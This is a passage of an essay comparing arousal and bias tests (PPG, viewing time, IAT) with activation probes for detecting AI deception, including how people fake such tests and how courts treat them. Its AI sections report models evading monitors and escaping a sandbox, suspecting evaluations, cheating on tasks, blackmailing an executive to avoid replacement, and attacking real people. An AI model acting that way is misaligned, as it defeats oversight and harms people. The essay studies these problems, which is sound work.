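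The rule has a drawback, as an invented example shows. Suppose the instruction really lowers every man's score by half a standard deviation. The table gives the number of men who would seem to have suppressed their arousal.

| Reliability of the test | Men with any drop | Men with a drop beyond measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 20% |

All the men in this example suppressed equally well, yet with a reliability of 0.7 the strict rule would count 91% of them as failures. The less reliable the test, the rarer suppression would look under this rule. The finding of Babchishin and colleagues is best read as showing that 83% of the men they tested gave no clear sign of suppression, which doesn't show that those men couldn't suppress.

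An evaluator would also want to know how many men changed category. Under the Minnesota cut-offs, a man whose score moved from −0.35 to −0.25 would go from "child arousal" to "undifferentiated", although that change is well within the noise. Another man's score could change by far more without changing his category.

### Suppression and reoffending

Some clinics use the suppression test to measure self-control. Clift and colleagues explain that these clinics assume someone who can control his arousal in the laboratory can also control it elsewhere. Babchishin and colleagues found no support for this assumption, because the ability to suppress arousal did not predict sexual reoffending. The index score under suppression did predict it, and each additional point was associated with a 17% higher rate of sexual reoffending among the sex offenders in the study (95% interval 4% to 32%).

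Clift and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their study of 132 adolescents, inability to suppress arousal to children after treatment was related to sexual reoffending over the next six years. But they describe that inability as the arousal that remained while a boy tried to suppress it, which is closer to the score that worked in the adult study. Suppose one person's response falls from 10 mm to 6 mm and another's from 4 mm to 3 mm. The first has shown more control but still has the larger remaining response. Both studies can be right if reoffending is related to the remaining response and not to the size of the drop.

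### When suppression does and doesn't spoil the test

The two studies disagree more on whether the test still works when people suppress their responses. Clift and colleagues found no evidence that any PPG index could separate their groups under suppression. Even with normal instructions, the test was only partly successful. Boys with male child victims responded more to child material than boys with female victims who were not children, but boys with female child victims did not. The suppression trials always came second. In the sildenafil trial, responses were much larger in the first session than in the second, so some of the loss among the adolescents may have come from familiarity with the procedure.

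The New Zealand prison data agree with the larger adult study. Jones found that men could make their responses smaller, but the indices calculated from those responses discriminated as well as before. This makes sense for z-scores, which don't depend on the absolute size of a man's responses. Most of these tests took place when men joined treatment voluntarily and had little to gain from completing it, so they may have tried less hard than someone facing indefinite confinement.

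Jones also searched the recordings of penile response, sweating and breathing for signs of suppression and found no reliable one. Clinics therefore can't rely on these recordings to identify the men who are suppressing and discard their results. Bickle and colleagues report that some laboratories film men's upper bodies or ask them to describe the material. These checks can show that a man wasn't paying attention, but a man can pay attention and still suppress his response.

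### An older dispute about faking

In *The Plethysmograph*, Barker and Howell (1992) called penile plethysmography (PPG) the best objective measure of male sexual arousal, but warned that men could control the results. They thought it was useful for treating known offenders because it avoided the distortions of self-report. They cited a patient who deceived his therapists for most of a seemingly successful two-year follow-up. The therapists later suggested that PPG might have alerted them.

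Simon and Schouten (1993), in *The Plethysmograph Reconsidered*, replied that a man with a reason to lie about his arousal has the same reason to fake his erection response. They called faking "a fundamental threat" to the test's validity. Methods of detecting it had improved, but detecting it only casts doubt on a result and doesn't reveal what the honest result would have been. They also rejected the idea that the test could be good enough for treatment but not for court, because both uses require the same evidence that a score measures what it is supposed to, even though the consequences differ.

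I think Simon and Schouten were right about the motive, but the later data suggest they overestimated how often men succeed at suppression, at least when researchers simply tell them to try.

Barker and Howell also reported Freund's more limited view that clinicians could be fairly confident only when a patient claimed to have improved and the test contradicted him. A man has no reason to fake an incriminating result, but a reassuring result could be real or faked.

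Suppose a man has a 50% chance of preferring children, and the test has the Canadian laboratory's sensitivity of 61% and specificity of 96%. A positive result raises the probability to 94%, and a negative one lowers it to 29%. If 17% of the men whom the test would have flagged escape by suppressing their responses, sensitivity falls to 51%. The probability is then 93% after a positive result and 34% after a negative one. Faking on this scale makes a negative result somewhat less reassuring, but the test's ordinary misses weaken it more. The calculation may even overstate the effect of faking, because the 61% came from men who denied the preference and may already have been suppressing their responses.

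### Knowing how a test works

A man taking a PPG test can see what the gauge measures. A viewing-time test depends more on the man not knowing that he is being timed, since he thinks only his ratings count. According to Yeomans and Kingston, someone who knows how the test works can fake the result without much difficulty, and some websites explain it. The test can therefore become less accurate as more people learn about it, even if the test itself doesn't change. A validation study of men who didn't know about the timing gives little idea of how well the test will work on a man whose lawyer has explained it.

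Testing cooperative people doesn't measure how well a method works on people who try to beat it. The brain-imaging experiment identified the stolen object for 90% of its participants, but they were volunteers who lied as instructed, so the 90% doesn't apply to people who are also trying to defeat the scanner. IAT studies in which people have no reason to hide an attitude don't measure resistance to faking either.

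### Three ways a probe could be defeated

A model that has read about probes may know how they work but still be unable to change their results. A probe could fail for three reasons, and only one closely resembles a man suppressing his arousal.

In AI models, the closest equivalent to suppression in people is **deliberate control of activations**, in which a model changes its internal activity to affect a probe's score. The PPG study's design would work well for testing this. Researchers could compare a model's scores with and without an instruction to suppress, then check whether the difference was larger than the one harmless rewordings produce. They would also have to check that the model was still lying, since a model that becomes honest should get a lower score.

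Training pressure can make a model evasive without any intention on the model's part. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that optimizing a model against a lie detector can produce evasion instead of honesty. Something similar may happen when therapists use PPG to judge whether treatment has worked. Barker and Howell mention a report in which PPG had shown a cure but the treatment had failed clinically at follow-up.

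The third is **evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested, or might be. A model that behaves well only during tests can pass them even if the probe works perfectly, because there is no lie for the probe to detect.

There is more evidence about models' control over their written reasoning than over their activations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested models and concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they expected.

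凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. It also reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads text can therefore miss more of a model's thinking, which makes probes more desirable but not more accurate.

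In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. The monitor saw only the models' actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure is more relevant to what the model can do, and the 16% figure to what it did when asked. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

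### Models that suspect a test

AISI also found that in 96% of cases, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

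The 96% shows how often the model thought about being tested, but not how often the thought changed what it did. Anthropic's audit came closer to measuring the effect on behavior. An investigator used tools that read the model's internals, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema rightly complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behavior, or even in which direction. The 43% also depends on internal readings, so it raises the same questions about validity as a probe for lies.

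According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be under test. The rise from 29% to 96% can't show how fast awareness is growing, because different organizations produced the two figures with different tests.

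Adding or removing a hint that a conversation is a test gives more direct evidence of how the hint affects a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, sometimes adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop that large would matter to evaluators. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, though it almost never cheated on most of the tasks designed to catch cheating.

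OpenAI's results differ. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look less safe than it is, and researchers who check only whether it noticed the test would miss this.

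That complicates Freund's rule that an incriminating result deserves more trust, but AISI's own experience supports the rule. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it suspects a simulation. I agree, because the suspicion may be wrong, and then the harm would be real. Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason to be careful when estimating how often that behavior would occur in normal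 use.

### Calibrating a probe on test scenarios

Evaluation awareness can distort a probe's accuracy even if it doesn't change the model's behavior. Developers usually measure how many lies a probe catches in scenarios they have written. If a model recognizes those scenarios as tests, its activations may reflect that recognition as well as the lie, and the probe may respond to both.

Suppose that a probe's score rises by 3 points when a model lies and by another 3 when the model is aware of being tested, and that the probe flags any score above 5. In a test, the probe flags a lie, which scores 6, but not an honest answer, which scores 3, so it makes no errors. In real use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, a lie scores only 3 and the probe misses it. The detection rate falls from 100% to zero, although the model and the probe are the same. Awareness could also lower the score, in which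 case the probe would catch more lies in use than in testing.

If a model mentions being tested in 96% of conversations, looking only at the others is a poor solution. Of 500 lies, only about 20 would remain. If the probe caught 16 of them, its observed detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Those 20 conversations may also be unusual, and the model may have recognized the test without writing about it.

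A better check is to run the probe on pairs of conversations that differ only in whether they look like tests. For honest answers, the difference in scores estimates how much awareness of being tested adds to the score. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest also varying the apparent purpose of the test, since announcing a test may have little effect by itself. Developers can set the false-alarm rate on real conversations, which are plentiful, but they can't measure the detection rate this way because they rarely have confirmed lies from real use.

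This is less of a problem for PPG, because a man knows he is being assessed in both a validation study and a clinic, though he has more at stake in the clinic. A developer who calibrates a probe in tests and then runs it on ordinary conversations may be calibrating it when the model suspects a test and using it when the model doesn't. How much this matters depends on how often the model also suspects a test in real use, which the 96% figure doesn't measure. Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones, so the suspicion isn't confined to simulations. If a model suspected a test nearly everywhere, a probe calibrated on test scenarios might work fairly well in real use, but the model might also treat real harm as part of a test.

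## Whether scores predict or control later conduct

Clinics and developers test for concealed preferences because they want to know what a person or model will do later. Most studies of people record test scores and check later who misbehaved. Most studies of models instead change what the test is supposed to measure and check whether conduct changes with it, because changing a model's activations takes only minutes.

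### Reoffending after a PPG test

In *Predicting Relapse* (1998), Hanson and Bussière pooled 61 follow-up studies of sex offenders, about 13% of whom committed a new sexual offence within four to five years. Sexual interest in children, as measured by PPG, was the strongest single predictor, with a correlation of 0.32. Jones thinks such results are the main reason clinics still use the test. A 2004 follow-up analysis found that reoffenders scored only 0.32 standard deviations higher than other offenders, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.59. In the part of their meta-analysis that covers reoffending, McPhail and colleagues pooled 16 samples with 2,709 men and again found that PPG scores predicted sexual reoffending. *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?* describes the effects as moderate.

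Jones followed 528 New Zealand men for an average of 5.7 years after prison. Forty-one had a new conviction for a sexual offence, 29 of them for offences against children under 16. The size of a man's responses did not predict reconviction. The median largest response to child material was 4.8 mm among the 29 men and 5.4 mm among the rest. Scores that compared responses to minors with responses to adults were better predictors, with an AUROC of 0.63. The best of these scores reached 0.69 among men who had offended outside their family, but only 0.53 among men who had offended only against relatives.

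The 0.69 is based on only 18 reoffenders, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.82. Jones also tried many scores on several subgroups without correcting for the number of tests, and the best of many noisy results is usually too high.

Jones also applied the Canadian laboratory's cut-off, which flags a man if his highest z-score for minors is at least 0.25 above his highest for adults. It flagged 348 of the 528 men, including 26 of the 29 who were later convicted of another offence against a child. About 7.5% of the flagged men had such a conviction, compared with 1.7% of the others. More than nine in ten flagged men therefore had no such conviction, though some of them may have reoffended without anyone finding out.

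### Prediction without explanation

In the same data, 7.6% of the men of European descent had a new conviction for an offence against a child, compared with 1.9% of the other men. Ancestry therefore predicted reoffending about as well as the PPG cut-off did, although it does not measure sexual interest in children. The men of European descent were more likely to have had male or unrelated victims, which might explain part of the difference.

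PPG scores could also predict reoffending for reasons other than preference. Older men had smaller responses in Jones's data, and older offenders generally reoffend less, so a raw response could predict reoffending partly because it varies with age.

Evaluators already have a man's criminal record, so a test needs to improve on predictions made from the record alone. An invented example shows how a test can predict reoffending but add nothing to the record. Of 100 men with long records, 30 reoffend, and of 100 men with short records, ten do. The test flags 70 of the men with long records and 30 of the men with short ones, but within each group, flagged and unflagged men are equally likely to reoffend. Overall, 24 of the 100 flagged men reoffend and 16 of the 100 unflagged men do, only because more of the flagged men have long records.

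McPhail tested whether responses to pictures of children predicted sexual reoffending in 261 Canadian men, 29% of whom sexually reoffended over an average of 12 years. Men who responded more were more likely to reoffend. But after McPhail accounted for Static-99R, a ten-item risk score based largely on criminal history and age, the response no longer significantly improved the prediction.

Dividing the men into two groups by score did improve prediction. Among the 91 men who had offended against children under 14, 75% of those whom McPhail classified as preferring children reoffended, compared with 24% of the rest. The difference remained after the adjustment for Static-99R. However, McPhail tried several ways of dividing the scores, and the cut-off came from an earlier analysis that included men from the same institution, so the result needs to be repeated with new men.

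### Whether treatment changes conduct

If a preference for children leads some men to offend, weakening it should reduce their offending. McPhail pooled treatment studies and found that behavioral methods lowered arousal to children by about 0.6 standard deviations, without raising arousal to adults. Most of the studies had no untreated comparison group, so familiarity with the test could explain some of the drop. McPhail thinks the men probably learned to control their arousal better and that the results don't show a change in sexual orientation. Only two of the PPG studies examined whether the change in arousal predicted reoffending.

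Jones had tests from before and after treatment for 286 of the released men. The second test predicted new offences against children about as well as the first, with AUROCs of up to 0.65, but the change between the tests did not predict them. Each man's largest response fell by a median of 1.8 mm among the 16 who offended against a child again, and by 0.75 mm among the others.

Jones reasonably concludes that clinics gain little by repeating the test after treatment, but the result doesn't show that a preference has no effect on conduct. The men's relative preferences hardly changed during treatment, a difference between two noisy scores is even noisier, and 16 reoffenders are too few to reveal a modest effect. If treatment mainly teaches men to suppress arousal in the laboratory, the result also fits Babchishin and colleagues' finding that this ability doesn't predict reoffending.

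Drug treatment is harder to interpret. In four small studies with 32 men in total, it lowered arousal to children by about as much as behavioral methods did. Some of the drugs lower testosterone, which reduces sexual desire in general. If a man stops offending while taking one of these, he may still have the same preference but less interest in any kind of sex.

### The IAT and discrimination

Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 research reports in 2009 and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behavior, judgments or bodily responses. Self-reports did better overall, at 0.36, but for behavior between Black and white people they averaged 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the IAT. This supported the idea that the test is most useful when people have something to hide. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues looked at a larger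 set of studies on race and ethnicity. They found an average correlation of only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in behavior, and concluded that the IAT did no better than simple questionnaires.

A third meta-analysis, by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), covered 217 reports with 36,071 participants and found that the correlation between IAT scores and behavior depended heavily on study design. It averaged 0.37 in 13 studies that set out to test the correlation, used a standard IAT with clearly opposed attributes, compared people's behavior towards two groups, and measured behavior that closely matched the attitude. It averaged 0.02 in six studies that did poorly on these features. The features are sensible, but both averages come from few studies, and an employer who gives staff a general race IAT can't assume that the 0.37 applies to the staff's hiring decisions.

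*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019), a review that recommends ways to improve such tests, calls their predictive value weak. It cites a 90% prediction interval from −0.14 to 0.32, roughly where a new study's correlation would probably fall. It also reports that the IAT adds only 1–5% to what self-reports predict. One possible reason is that the test measures liking, while behavior may depend more on wanting. Another is that behavior depends on the situation, which the test usually ignores.

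Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued in a 2015 reply to Oswald and colleagues that small effects can matter when they apply to many people or to the same person repeatedly. For example, an applicant who must pass five interviews, with a 50% chance in each, has a 3.1% chance of passing all five. If bias lowers the chance in each interview to 48%, the chance of passing all five falls to 2.5%, so about 18% fewer such applicants get the job.

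This reply is right about size, but it assumes that the bias influences each decision. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) examined that assumption in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, which covered 492 studies and 87,418 participants. They found that short exercises could change scores on the IAT and similar tests, though usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The exercises generally had trivial effects on behavior, and the changes in scores didn't explain the changes in behavior.

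The finding is strong evidence against trying to reduce discrimination with exercises that only shift test scores, but weaker evidence that the underlying attitudes have no effect. Even if the whole correlation of 0.14 were causal, lowering scores by 0.3 standard deviations would change behavior by only 0.04 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.14). A single experiment would need almost 9,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Most of the studies also involved one session and measured short-term changes, so they couldn't show what a lasting change in attitude would do.

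### Readings taken before a model misbehaves

Much less follow-up evidence exists for AI models. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) presents detectors that use an agent's activations during a task to predict whether it will later act honestly or deceptively. Even when the researchers excluded the last seven steps before the decisive one, a detector had an AUROC of 0.904 and a balanced accuracy of 83%.

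A reading that predicts deception could give a developer time to intervene, but it comes from the same run as the deception. Some runs may put the agent under more pressure than others, and a detector that responded to the pressure could predict deception without detecting an intention to deceive. Similarly, someone who sees a driver stuck in traffic can predict that she will be late without knowing whether she is usually punctual.

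*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closer to a real forecast. The study took readings from a model, trained it on narrow sets of examples, and measured how much the model's responses to different prompts shifted. The readings correlated with the later shifts at nearly 0.8, much higher than the correlations for PPG or the IAT. But readings for one training set predicted the shifts from another almost as well, and even a control set of educational examples moved the model in the same direction on average. The readings mostly identified prompts that were easy to shift and didn't identify which training would make the model worse.

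*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) examines whether internal readings change along with behavior, much as Jones did for treatment, and reports that they generally do. Training on example answers changed both the models' conduct and how clearly their activations separated related concepts, while a form of training with rewards mostly preserved both. But training changes many things at once, so this doesn't show that the internal changes caused the changes in conduct.

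None of these studies tests whether a model's probe score predicts its later misbehavior in unrelated tasks. To find out, researchers could fix the probe and its threshold in advance, then score many separately trained models on ordinary tasks. They would later give the same models different tasks with opportunities to misbehave, and have people who didn't know the scores judge their behavior. Since each model counts as one subject, such a study could easily be too small. If ten of 50 models misbehaved and the AUROC was 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90.

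To add much, the probe would also need to improve on what developers already know, as PPG has to improve on a criminal record. A model's training data may be the closest equivalent to that record. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure. The probe would have to outperform its forecaster, which, without running the model, does well above chance at predicting which failures will become more common after training.

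### Pushing a model along a direction

In a follow-up study, some third factor may cause both the score and the conduct. Steering experiments avoid this problem because the researchers themselves decide when to change the activations. They calculate

*x′ = x + α × d*,

where *x* is the list of activations, *d* is a direction such as a probe's weights, and *α* sets the strength of the push.

In the two-activation example from the start, adding the direction (3, 1) to the honest answer at (2, 2) moves it to (5, 3), the position of one of the lies, and raises the probe's score from −3 to 7. Adding this direction always raises the score because the probe measures activations along it, so the experiment is informative only if the model's behavior also changes.

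Researchers can also remove the direction to see whether the behavior stops. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of what determines the language a model writes in, did this by setting the activations along the direction to their average value. As a control, the study also pushed the model equally hard in random directions. If random pushes have the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction.

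Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, ran such a control on Llama 3.1 70B. He gave the model situations with an incentive to deceive, and another model rated how much its replies fabricated, from 0 to 100. The average was 6.2 without steering. Adding a direction taken from instructed deception raised the average to 84.8, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 1.3. So this direction can make the model deceive without being told to, which a correlation alone couldn't show.

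Luikham then took the cases in which the model had fabricated something and tried to make it honest. Subtracting the direction worked in 97% of them, but random directions also worked in 35% on average, so the direction can't be credited with the full 97%. The random directions may have worked in some cases by disrupting the model. If the model's replies vary from run to run, other cases might have changed without any intervention, since he had chosen ones that produced a fabrication the first time.

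A direction in a model's activations that detects something well may be useless for controlling it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The researchers then pushed the model along the difference between the average activations for each kind, which should have made it refuse more questions about invented things. It refused fewer and made up more answers. In another test, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in formatting marks, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

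Luikham found a similar mismatch. A probe for uninstructed deception had an AUROC of only 0.60 at the last token of the prompt, but directions taken from that token steered the model best. Developers therefore can't use a probe's accuracy to predict whether removing its direction will make a model safer.

A failed push doesn't show that the model ignores the information either. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) added a deception direction to honest answers and subtracted it from lies, and neither worked in eight attempts. A method that works 30% of the time would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The model might also use the information in a way that one push can't reproduce. The same caution applies to Jayabahu's experiment, where pushing along a successful probe's direction made almost none of the model's lies truthful.

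### Why a direction that changes behavior may not be a goal

Even when steering clearly changes behavior, it may do so through a different mechanism. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write stories about characters with those emotions. They steered an early version of the model in a test where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it.

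The "desperate" direction affects how often the model blackmails someone, but it doesn't represent a goal of blackmail. It also made the model cheat more on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly. If the researchers had found the direction by comparing blackmail with harmless replies, they might have called it a "blackmail goal", and the steering results would have seemed to confirm that label. Weakening the "nervous" direction also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant. Alcohol can similarly make people more aggressive without giving them a plan to hurt anyone.

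The effect can also change with the strength of the push. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong one made the model reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed the model's leverage. Researchers who tried only the strong push could have concluded that anger reduces blackmail.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the full paper on this research, also tested the model's preferences between 64 activities. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the more the model tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.71. Strengthening that direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to take it from winning half of its comparisons to winning about 77%. The direction clearly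 influences these choices. But the team found that such directions mainly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, so a high reading doesn't show a lasting preference.

Outside critics accept that the directions influence output but dispute the emotion label. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that human emotions also reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, and that Anthropic hasn't shown this in the model. Steering can't settle this dispute, because it has the same effect on output whatever researchers call the direction.

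*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that deception and power-seeking are among the easiest behaviors to amplify by steering. It suggests that they act like primitive drives, which is more than this result supports. They could also be easy to amplify because the training text contains many deceptive and power-hungry characters whom a model can imitate.

Strong pushes can also make a model's replies less coherent, as happened above a certain strength in Luikham's experiment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering made models mention being tested more often, but large pushes could produce empty or garbled output. A garbled reply may count as "not deceptive", so researchers should check that a steered model can still do ordinary tasks. With weak pushes, researchers may miss an effect that exists. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation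 Awareness* (2026), a model had learned to produce a marker when it seemed to be under evaluation. Telling the model that it wasn't being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, but steering its activations was less effective.

Pushes of ordinary size would be better evidence for a goal if they affected many different actions serving the same end. The model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained to please reward models is a good test case. If a direction represented that goal, strengthening it should make the model exploit whichever reward-model flaw fits the task, for example by adding chocolate to a recipe. Removing the direction should stop all of these tricks, including those the model was never rewarded for, but leave the model able to write a good recipe.

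## What happened when courts and governments used the tests

Governments and courts have acted on the results of these tests for about seventy years, often before anyone knew how accurate the tests were. PPG began partly as a government test. In Czechoslovakia in the late 1950s, homosexual men could avoid military service, and officials suspected that some conscripts were falsely claiming to be homosexual. *Penile Polygraphy* (2019), a note in the Vanderbilt Law Review, describes how officials checked these claims with Kurt Freund's volume gauge. They showed each man pictures of men, women and children, and took the largest response as a sign of his real preference.

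To cheat on this test, a person had to produce a response rather than hide one. Its errors also harmed different people than the errors of later tests did. A homosexual man who was too nervous to respond could be mistaken for a fraud and end up in the army.

Freund also tried to make homosexual men heterosexual through aversion therapy. When he followed up his patients, he found few lasting changes. He argued that the state should stop punishing homosexual acts, and Czechoslovakia decriminalised such acts between adults in 1961. Freund emigrated to Canada in 1968 and worked mainly on detecting sexual interest in children, which is now the main use of PPG.

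In the early 1960s, Canada's government paid the psychologist Frank Robert Wake to find a way of identifying homosexual civil servants, whom security officials considered open to blackmail. His device, nicknamed the "fruit machine", photographed people's pupils while they looked at pictures of men and women. It was meant to detect interest from widening pupils, but pupils also widen when a picture is darker. The government dropped the project in 1967 without getting a working test, but officials continued to identify homosexual civil servants through surveillance and interrogation, and to dismiss them.

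### Asylum seekers

The Czech Republic later used PPG on men who sought asylum because they faced persecution as homosexuals. The practice became more widely known in 2009, when a German court stopped an Iranian man from being transferred to the Czech Republic, partly because he might have to take the test. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights criticised it the following year. Czech officials replied that they had tested only a few men, all with written consent, but a man who fears deportation cannot easily refuse.

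The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such tests in *A, B and C* (2014), a case about three asylum seekers who said they were gay and whom the Dutch authorities did not believe. One had offered to take a test of his homosexuality, and another had submitted a film of himself. The court ruled that authorities may not accept either kind of evidence, even when an applicant offers it, because it violates human dignity and doesn't necessarily prove anything. It added that accepting such evidence from some applicants would in effect lead authorities to require it from everyone.

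In *F* (2018), the same court considered the case of a Nigerian man seeking asylum in Hungary. A psychologist had asked him to draw a person in the rain and to interpret inkblots, and had concluded that the results did not confirm his homosexuality. The court ruled that authorities may consult experts, but may not base a decision on an expert's report alone or use personality tests of this kind to assess sexual orientation. It doubted that an asylum seeker's consent to such tests is free. It also required experts' methods to be reliable by the standards of the international scientific community.

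### What courts ask of expert evidence

In 1923, an American court considered whether to admit evidence from an early lie detector. James Frye, who was on trial for murder, wanted an expert to testify that he had passed a test based on blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States*, a court in Washington refused because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Many courts followed this rule for decades. It is easy to apply, but the result depends on which experts a judge counts as the field. For example, polygraph examiners accept the polygraph much more readily than academic psychologists do.

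In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the science themselves. It suggested several questions:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and have its results been published?
- What is its known or likely error rate, and do standards control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

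No single answer decides the matter. Judges call evidence that passes "reliable", but by this they mean roughly what psychologists call valid.

States can set their own rules. *Penile Polygraphy* explains that Tennessee requires scientific evidence to "substantially assist" the judge or jury, while the federal rule requires only that it help. Tennessee judges may also ask whether the expert did the research independently of any lawsuit, and whether there is a gap between the data and the expert's opinion. For PPG, that gap is between data on a man's arousal and an opinion about his future conduct.

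Canada's courts give "special scrutiny" to new scientific methods and apply it more strictly the closer the evidence comes to the question of guilt. They have also kept out the polygraph. *The Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Canada* (Glancy and Bradford, 2007) describes an earlier ruling that excluded it as evidence "cloaked under the mystique of science". According to a 2012 count, 29 US states never admitted polygraph results and 15 admitted them only if both sides had agreed before the test. New Mexico was the only state to admit them routinely.

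### PPG as proof of guilt or innocence

In the leading cases on PPG at trial, defendants wanted to use it to show their innocence. In *United States v. Powers* (1995), the defendant offered PPG results to show that he did not have the characteristics of a pedophile. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude them. It accepted that the test was useful in treatment, but found that scientists had no accepted standards for it.

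The Supreme Court of Canada gave a fuller analysis in *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000). The accused was on trial for sexually assaulting two young boys in his care. A psychiatrist, Édouard Beltrami, was ready to testify that people who commit such offences usually have a distinctive sexual disorder, that PPG and a personality test had found no such disorder in the accused, and that he was therefore unlikely to be guilty. The trial judge excluded this evidence and convicted him. An appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court restored the conviction.

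Each step of Beltrami's argument had a problem. His distinctive group was so broad that it included people who acted under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and PPG can't rule such people out. He couldn't answer detailed questions about how the tests had been run, and nobody who had run them testified. He reported that PPG detected only 47.5% of sexual deviants, though he mentioned unnamed studies in Montreal in which the figure was as high as 87% for more unusual preferences.

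The difference between those two figures greatly changes how much a negative result should lower suspicion. Beltrami also described positive results as 97.4% reliable, which can be read as the test's specificity. Suppose the court had started with a 50% probability that the accused was sexually interested in children. A negative result would lower that probability to 35% if the test's sensitivity were 47.5%, and to 12% if it were 87%. Even 12% wouldn't show that he was innocent, since some men without the preference commit such offences.

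The court accepted that clinics used PPG to follow the progress of men who admitted a sexual disorder, but Beltrami was using it for a new purpose, on a man who denied having one. The court reasoned that a test can be reliable enough to be useful in therapy but not reliable enough to identify or exclude a suspect. Similarly, a probe that is useful for selecting conversations for a person to read may be far too inaccurate to prove that a model has a hidden goal.

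*The Use of Phallometric Evidence in Canadian Criminal Law* (Purcell, Chandler and Fedoroff, 2015) found that Canadian criminal courts had not used PPG to decide guilt since this ruling, though lawyers had tried several times to introduce it. The paper also reports an objection from Glancy and Bradford, who agreed that PPG shouldn't decide guilt but thought that poor presentation of the evidence had hampered the court's analysis.

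### PPG at sentencing

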